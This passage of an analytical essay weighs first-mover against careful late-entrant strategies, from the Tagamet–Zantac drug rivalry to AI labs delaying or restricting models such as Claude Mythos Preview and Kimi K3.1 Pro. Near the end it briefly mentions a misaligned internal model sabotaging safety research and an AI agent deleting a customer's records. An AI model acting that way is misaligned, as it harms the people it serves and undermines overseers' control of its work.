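| Months after the first drug | – | 37 | 61 to 108 |
| Prescriptions in the final month | 832,000 | 1,539,000 | 268,000 |
| Average monthly marketing | $1.7 million | $1.5 million | $1.6 million |

In both markets, the better late drug overtook the first drug in sales, and none of the other nine late drugs came close to doing so. In the model Shankar and colleagues fitted to the sales, the better drugs had a repeat-prescription rate about a third higher than the first drugs'. As the better drugs spread, they also slowed the first drugs' growth and made the first drugs' marketing less effective, while the other late drugs had neither effect.

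Heavier marketing may have helped in the first market, although the averages cover different years. It can't explain the result in the second market, where the better drug overtook its rival with less marketing spending.

Shankar and colleagues also estimated how much later a better drug could launch and still have as many potential users as the first. A drug that doctors rated 2% better could launch 38 months later, and one rated 15% better could launch 118 months later, a difference of about six months for each additional 1%.

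The total waiting times are probably too long. The same equation implies that a drug no better than the first could arrive 26 months late without losing any potential users. The data cover only 13 brands, and both of the better drugs arrived second, so it is hard to separate the effect of quality from that of timing. The doctors also rated the drugs after the drugs had succeeded or failed, which may have influenced their ratings.

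Shankar and colleagues chose two markets in which a better late drug had succeeded, so their study can't show how often such drugs succeed. Its main lesson is that arriving late without a clear improvement, as the other nine drugs did, left a drug with about a quarter to a third of the first drug's prescriptions.

### Tagamet and Zantac

Drug companies call the first drug of its kind "first in class" and the most effective or safest one "best in class". The ulcer drug Zantac overtook the earlier Tagamet, and Dai and colleagues use it as their example of a successful second mover.

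Smith Kline & French launched Tagamet in Britain in November 1976 and in the United States in August 1977. It was the first widely used drug to reduce stomach acid by blocking histamine, and it let many patients avoid surgery. It became the first drug to earn more than $1 billion in a year.

Glaxo started work before Tagamet had succeeded. Smith Kline's scientists had published the underlying discovery in 1972, and Glaxo's chemists first made the compound in Zantac in 1977. Zantac went on sale in Britain in 1981 and in the United States in 1983. Glaxo therefore falls between the two followers in the earlier models, one of which starts work on the same day as the leader and the other only after the leader's launch.

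The two drugs healed ulcers about equally well, but Zantac was easier and safer to take. Patients initially took Tagamet four times a day and Zantac twice. Tagamet also interfered with the breakdown of other medicines, including the blood thinner warfarin, and it sometimes caused breast growth in men. Zantac had much less of either effect. Glaxo charged more for Zantac than Smith Kline did for Tagamet. Glaxo had few sales staff in the United States, so it arranged for Hoffmann-La Roche's sales staff to promote Zantac too.

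The first of the two anonymous markets in the previous table is probably the American market for ulcer drugs. If its first month is August 1977, the later dates closely match the arrival of Zantac and of two similar drugs, Pepcid in late 1986 and Axid in spring 1988. The final month would then be August 1990, when doctors wrote 74% more prescriptions for Zantac than for Tagamet. By the late 1980s, Zantac was the best-selling prescription drug in the world.

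If the identification is right, Tagamet's prescriptions that month were still almost exactly at their average since launch. The market had grown enough for the early, weaker product to survive alongside the later, better one, as in the entry models.

The case is encouraging for a careful developer because safety was part of what made Zantac better. But that safety benefited the patient taking the drug, so doctors had every reason to value it. Doctors also faced little pressure to consider prices at the time, according to Shankar and colleagues, so Glaxo could charge more without losing many prescriptions.

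Doctors could favor a drug only for safety advantages they knew about. In 2020, American regulators asked companies to withdraw all versions of Zantac's active ingredient because the ingredient could break down into a probable carcinogen during storage. By then, Zantac had long since lost its lead to Losec, a more powerful acid-reducing drug that reached the market in 1988 and became the world's best-selling medicine in the 1990s.

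### Profit over the life of a market

Market share is a poor guide to whether entering later is more profitable. A pioneer may earn a great deal before it loses its lead, and some start-ups enter early hoping to sell to a larger rival.

Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage*, found that pioneers were more profitable than later entrants for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Pioneers kept an advantage in sales but had higher costs. Boulding and Christen describe the overall result as a long-term profit disadvantage.

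A pioneer's later profit deficit does not necessarily make entering second more profitable overall, because earlier profits are worth more. At a discount rate of 10%, the first 12 to 14 years account for 70% to 75% of the present value of a constant income. If the pioneer's early lead in yearly profit were as large as its later deficit, going first would still have been more profitable.

Firms also choose when to enter, so differences in success between pioneers and followers may reflect other differences between the firms, not just their timing. A company with an excellent laboratory may be able to launch first, and would have done well whenever it launched. A large company may wait because it knows it can catch up. IBM, General Electric and Procter & Gamble all overtook pioneers in the categories that Golder and Tellis studied, and all three had money, factories and sales staff that most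 late entrants lack. Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to their willingness to commit large resources.

Adjusting for these differences can change the result. Golder and Tellis cite a study of consumer goods in which pioneers had an average market share of 29%, but the estimated effect of pioneering became slightly negative and statistically insignificant after the researchers adjusted for quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors. This adjustment may go too far, since a pioneer may have better products or fewer competitors because it entered first. Boulding and Christen treat the order of entry as a choice and find strong support for doing so, but studies of this kind cannot randomly assign firms to enter early or late.

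The early firm can also use its profits to stay ahead. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how Samsung was first to market with several generations of memory chips. Each time, it initially had a dominant share and faced little price competition, and it reinvested the profits in the next generation. Gillette also stayed ahead by innovating repeatedly, after overtaking the pioneer of the safety razor. A late firm with a better product may therefore have to keep improving it to keep its lead.

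### Cheaper and faster imitation

Followers have often been able to enter for less than the pioneer paid. Lieberman and Montgomery cite 1981 research in which imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's costs. Rivals had duplicated 60% of the innovations within four years. The 65% figure is below the 77% threshold for a waiting game in the earlier imitation example, although the threshold is lower where competition is fierce.

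Followers have also become faster. Poletti and colleagues report that, for 46 products that later proved important, the average time before a new product faced a competitor fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years in the early 1980s. Their own data, which run to 2004, show that pioneers' time alone on the market continued to shrink, while the time between the second and third entrants shrank only slightly.

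Faster imitation helps a careful developer at first, because the early firm has less time to win loyal customers. It becomes a problem once the developer launches, because the next rival may soon copy its improvements.

Firms sometimes wait in order to learn, as the models of uncertain markets predict. Dai and colleagues cite Décaire and Wittry (2022), who found that American oil and gas companies delayed drilling when they could expect to learn from a neighbour's wells. Because a well's results give some information about the ground nearby, the company that drills second can avoid a poor site by using results its neighbour paid for. Waiting gives that company better information, but it doesn't improve the oil.

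### When racing lowers quality

Research on proteins offers a rare chance to measure how competition affects the quality of finished work. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first to publish a structure gets most of the credit. They deposit their structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which includes objective measures of each structure's quality.

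In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) expected scientists to rush most on the most promising proteins, because those attract the most rivals. They found that structures that had looked more important in advance did draw more competition, and that scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

Scientists finished important proteins sooner, which any extra difficulty in working on them would not explain. Hill and Stein also found that the link between a protein's promise and low-quality work was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. This suggests that competition was at least partly responsible for the link.

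Scientists had to repeat work on the rushed structures, which lost part of the time saved by racing. Hill and Stein estimate that improving these structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971.

The penalty for coming second was small. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, compared teams that had been working on the same structure and found that those that came second received 21% fewer citations. In a 2023 draft of the study, coming second made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Scientists rushed their most important work even though a team that came second could expect to keep most of the reward.

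## What AI companies' release dates and sales show

In the entry models, a careful firm sells nothing until its better product is ready. AI companies seldom do this. They usually hold back one model for some weeks while still selling others, which costs them much less. There are only a few such cases, all since 2022, and the companies' sales changed for many other reasons over the same years.

### Anthropic's first Claude

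Anthropic came closest to waiting outside the market in 2022, when it had no product on sale and decided not to release an early version of Claude, the AI model it now sells. Its rival OpenAI then launched ChatGPT in November. Anthropic released the first public versions of Claude on 14 March 2023, according to the software developer Willison (2026). OpenAI released GPT-4, its next major model, on the same day, so Anthropic entered late without a clearly better product.

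Amodei explained the decision in a podcast interview in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he had feared that a release would set off an arms race and push rivals to ship powerful models without adequate safeguards. The race began anyway. Amodei called the choice "very commercially expensive", and NDTV reports that Anthropic lost the market lead because of it.

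Early revenue is consistent with Amodei's account. According to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), OpenAI reportedly took in $28 million in 2022 and was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023. Anthropic reached that rate only around the start of 2025. But Amodei was judging his own decision more than three years later, and nobody knows how well Claude would have sold in 2022.

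The next table compares the two companies' run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | About $5.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $9 billion | About $21 billion |
| Summer 2026 | $65 billion | Over $40 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | $81 billion | About $70 billion |

The last row comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and the others from You and Bye. OpenAI's first two figures are the two companies' combined revenue minus Anthropic's. Anthropic's numbers are somewhat inflated relative to OpenAI's because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

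Even so, Anthropic overtook a company that had been more than five times its size about a year and a half earlier. The 2022 delay probably contributed little to this. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's early focus on business customers, and The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* credits its coding tools. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, identifies Claude Opus 4.5 as the turning point in its report on business spending, *2026* (2026). That model, released in November 2025, could carry out long tasks with little supervision.

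Anthropic thus lost an early lead by delaying, but it recovered because it could still win customers three years later and because it and OpenAI were selling to different people. The Information reported that, at an earlier stage of the companies' growth, nearly all of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, while most of Anthropic's came from developers building on its models. A late firm in a vertically differentiated market needs a better product, but it can survive without one if it serves different customers.

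### Google's hurried Bard

Google also entered after ChatGPT, but it hurried. It asked employees to try its chatbot Bard before launch. One concluded that Bard was "a pathological liar", and another found that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, but Google launched it anyway in March 2023. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that Google gave less priority to its ethical commitments as it tried to keep up with competitors, based on accounts from 18 current and former workers and on internal documents.

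Bard was therefore both late and rushed, a combination that most of the entry models leave out.

Google was able to recover from the mistake. It replaced the models behind Bard and in February 2024 renamed the chatbot Gemini, after its newer models. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports that 24% of companies surveyed in August 2026 named Google's platform as their main one for running AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Google ranked second, behind OpenAI at 33% and ahead of Anthropic at 11%.

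Google did much worse by another measure. Menlo Ventures estimates that Google's share of what businesses spend on direct access to AI models fell from 21% to 9% in the year to autumn 2026. Bard is unlikely to be the reason, since Google had replaced it several times by then. The case mostly shows that a rich company can launch a weak product and then launch again, which the model of Dutta and colleagues does not allow. A small developer might not survive a weak first launch.

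### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports the company's concern that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences.

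Outsiders partly agreed. By the time of the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) concluded from this, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, that the restriction was needed. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

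Anthropic said it eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of Claude Mythos Preview's class safely, according to WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview?*. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it put one such model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

The US government then began to control when some models were available. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes both episodes in an October 2026 analysis of what it calls a de facto licensing system.

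*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary, distinguishes such a shutdown from a true pause, which applies to the next model, starts before release and follows a rule that the company accepted in advance. By that standard, the 19-day shutdown in June is not evidence of how careful Anthropic is. It may also have hurt Anthropic less than a voluntary delay of the same length would have, since officials were restraining its main rival too.

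Sales in those months are hard to read. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, lists Anthropic's reported revenue by quarter.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Anthropic's strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.8 billion | – | On general sale until Mythos Preview |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 141% | Restricted or withdrawn for most of the quarter |
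| July to September | $16.8 billion | 45% | On general sale |

Revenue grew fastest while the best model was off the market, but Anthropic was selling other models throughout, including Opus 4.8, which led independent tests of coding ability. The growth therefore doesn't show that the restriction was good for business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames the weaker third quarter on customers' dislike of several Claude models, data retention problems with Fable and a strong new model from OpenAI. Summer may also be a slow season.

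*Anthropic* (2026), by PitchBook's investment analysts, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) at six to 12 months. Suppose a lead starts to fade at that rate on the day a model is finished, and profit is proportional to the size of the lead. By this rough calculation, a nine-week wait loses 11% to 21% of the profit the lead would have earned, and a one-year wait loses 50% to 75%.

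Discounting, the main cost of waiting in the entry models, reduces the value of future profits by only about 10% a year. AI companies can therefore afford to hold a finished model for weeks, but waiting for years, as firms do in the entry models, would be ruinous unless the product kept improving. Anthropic waited nine weeks mainly so that other companies could repair their software, which did not give ordinary buyers a better product.

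### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot publishes its models' weights. Anyone can download these files and run the models, so Moonshot cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July 2026, five weeks after Anthropic's Fable 5, and Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, ranked the two models close together. Popular benchmarks supported that view, and K3 cost users slightly less, but it was far behind in mathematics and hacking, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests that the British and American government institutes ran before the weights were released. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi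 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

For the next version, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted to limit misuse, at a time when many people feared that AI would make hacking easier. The change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). K3.1 Pro was still much better at hacking than the unrestricted K3, which had scored 33%.

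Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December the model led all open-weight models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That ranking may have left out its closest Chinese competitor, Alibaba's new flagship, which had launched in mid-November without open weights.

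Moonshot kept its place even after removing the material. This kind of care costs a developer little revenue because most paying customers never use what is removed, and Moonshot could still advertise coding skills to rival the best American models. It also did not have to give its rivals a long head start. But first place on an index brings in no money by itself. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

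### Whether followers can catch up

A late developer needs the market to be open when it arrives, and by benchmark scores it is. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

The companies' relative revenues have also shifted quickly. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about 1.6 times OpenAI's in the summer, but less than 1.2 times by late November. Epoch AI had earlier found that, since each company first reached $1 billion a year in revenue, Anthropic's had grown about 10 times a year and OpenAI's about 3.4 times. Projecting those rates through the autumn would have shown Anthropic's lead widening, when in fact it shrank.

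It is less clear that customers change suppliers. Google's share of spending on direct access to models fell from 21% to 9%, but Menlo Ventures estimates that total business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold over the year. If spending on direct access grew as fast, Google's revenue from it would still have risen to 2.3 times its earlier level. New spending went to Anthropic, and existing customers may mostly have stayed with their suppliers.

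Many companies also buy from more than one supplier. Of the 45 in Marshall's survey that used Anthropic's agent platform, only 17 called it their main one, compared with 52 of the 75 that used OpenAI's. A company that already has accounts with both can easily move work between them. Price matters too. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes how Anthropic's resistance to discounts gave OpenAI a chance to win customers, and Axios found some customers looking into cheaper models.

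PitchBook expects customers to become less willing to switch providers. Companies use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as part of the systems that test and release their software, and PitchBook argues that a rival's better model would not displace it. If that is right, developers can win customers more easily now than they will in a few years, and one planning a long delay should worry more about customer lock-in than about falling behind on benchmarks.

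Because AI companies catch up with each other quickly, a careful developer can recover from a delay, but it will also soon lose any advantage it gained by waiting. In the entry models, the follower profits from its higher quality for as long as the market lasts, while an AI company has to rebuild its lead in quality every few months.

Catching up in scores doesn't guarantee revenue either. Open models account for 19% of business use but 4% of spending, according to Menlo Ventures. If both figures describe the same market, buyers pay less than a fifth as much per unit of use for open models as for closed ones. This is partly because anyone can run an open model without paying its developer.

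The Decoder raises the possibility that K3 may be weak at hacking because of distillation, meaning that Moonshot trained it partly on the answers of other companies' models. A follower can copy in this way only what the leader's customers can get. If distillation does explain the weakness, a company that withholds a dangerous skill from its customers also leaves rivals to develop it themselves.

### Whether buyers pay for safety

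Menlo Ventures sums up business spending in 2026 with the phrase "For now, money follows capability." The sales figures are consistent with that, but demand for safety would be hard to detect in them even if it existed.

Companies restrict models because the models are powerful, so a restricted model will tend to sell well once it reaches the market, whether or not buyers care about the restriction. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking, which came with large gains in other areas. It scored 97.6% on a set of problems from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6.

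The ideal test would compare two models of equal ability and price, one of them from a more careful developer. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to that in November 2026, when they had the same index score and, according to Parekh, the same top price. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $70 billion, though the difference in accounting may explain much of that gap. Investors valued them almost equally, at about $1.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion. So if buyers pay extra for Anthropic's reputation for safety, the premium is too small to see here. But the comparison is weak, because most of that revenue comes from contracts and habits that predate the tie, and because it assumes that Anthropic is the more careful developer.

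Reliability is easier to sell than protection for outsiders, because the buyer bears the loss when, for example, its AI agent deletes its records. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that failures do more damage as models take more actions on a user's behalf, and that they can make business customers lose trust in the developer. But an agent that finishes the job without deleting anything is also more capable, so buyers who want reliability will often choose the same product as those who want capability.

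One large buyer, the US government, has objected to a safety restriction. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company has warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases.

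Anthropic's revenue rose steeply in the months after that order, so it could afford to lose one buyer, even the federal government. Some private customers may have liked the refusal, but neither that possibility nor the rise in revenue is evidence that they bought from Anthropic because of it.

These cases also leave out careful developers that failed. Anthropic, Google and Moonshot are still in business, like the surviving pioneers in the old market surveys. A lab that delayed its first model in 2022 and then ran out of money would have left no sales to examine.

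### Whether launched models improve faster

A company that launches early earns money it can spend on its next model. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys computing power, and computing power produces better AI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure is roughly 60% of that quarter's revenue.

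Yet a company doesn't have to sell every model for the loop to work. Anthropic used income from older models, together with investors' money, to build Mythos Preview, which the public could not buy. It was far better than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had been selling since February. The loop favors companies that have something to sell, so it hurts a careful developer only if that developer has no other product, as was the case with Anthropic in 2022.

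Companies may also learn from their users, who find faults that testers miss. None of these figures separates that benefit from the benefit of having sales revenue to spend.

Unreleased models can help build their own successors. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to automate AI development and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company that keeps its best model for internal use could therefore fall behind in sales while pulling ahead in research. Keeping the model internal would not by itself make the company safer. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that a misaligned model used inside the company could undermine its safety research or introduce weaknesses into later models.

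On paper, Anthropic has enough money that it could get through a long delay. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, enough for more than three years of computing at the third-quarter rate. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's signed purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, of which $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030. That comes to about $108 billion a year, a third more than its annual revenue at the October rate. With those commitments, Anthropic can hold a model for nine weeks, but it needs its sales to keep growing.

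### Who counts as careful

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind, and replaced it with published goals on which it grades itself. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Kaplan argued that the change renewed the company's commitment to safety, because one company's pause would not make the world safer while the others kept moving fast.

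Kaplan's reasoning fits the earlier result that an open-ended promise to wait hurts the firm that makes it. But every participant in a race can make the same argument, and it leaves the company free to decide each time whether waiting is worthwhile.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the abandoned pause commitment. The Next Web's report, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree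 about what a safe company would do.

Some of the criticism comes from inside the companies. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports.

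Axios reported in late November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Much of this dispute is about two different decisions, so both sides can be right. Anthropic was careful in selling Mythos Preview, and its critics object to how fast it builds such models. A restricted release reduces the danger from customers' misuse. But if the danger comes from development itself, as it does in the later race models, holding back sales while building at full speed does little to reduce it.

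Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its development alone. On his reading, the outside evaluation addresses part of the statement's criticism, but the rest, about slowing down, is correct.

Shareholders are unlikely to force Anthropic to rush. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance profit against the company's public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they can choose whether to be patient with a release. A trust with no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that, even so, nobody is set up to stop the next model, including managers, customers, suppliers of computing power, shareholders and the trust.
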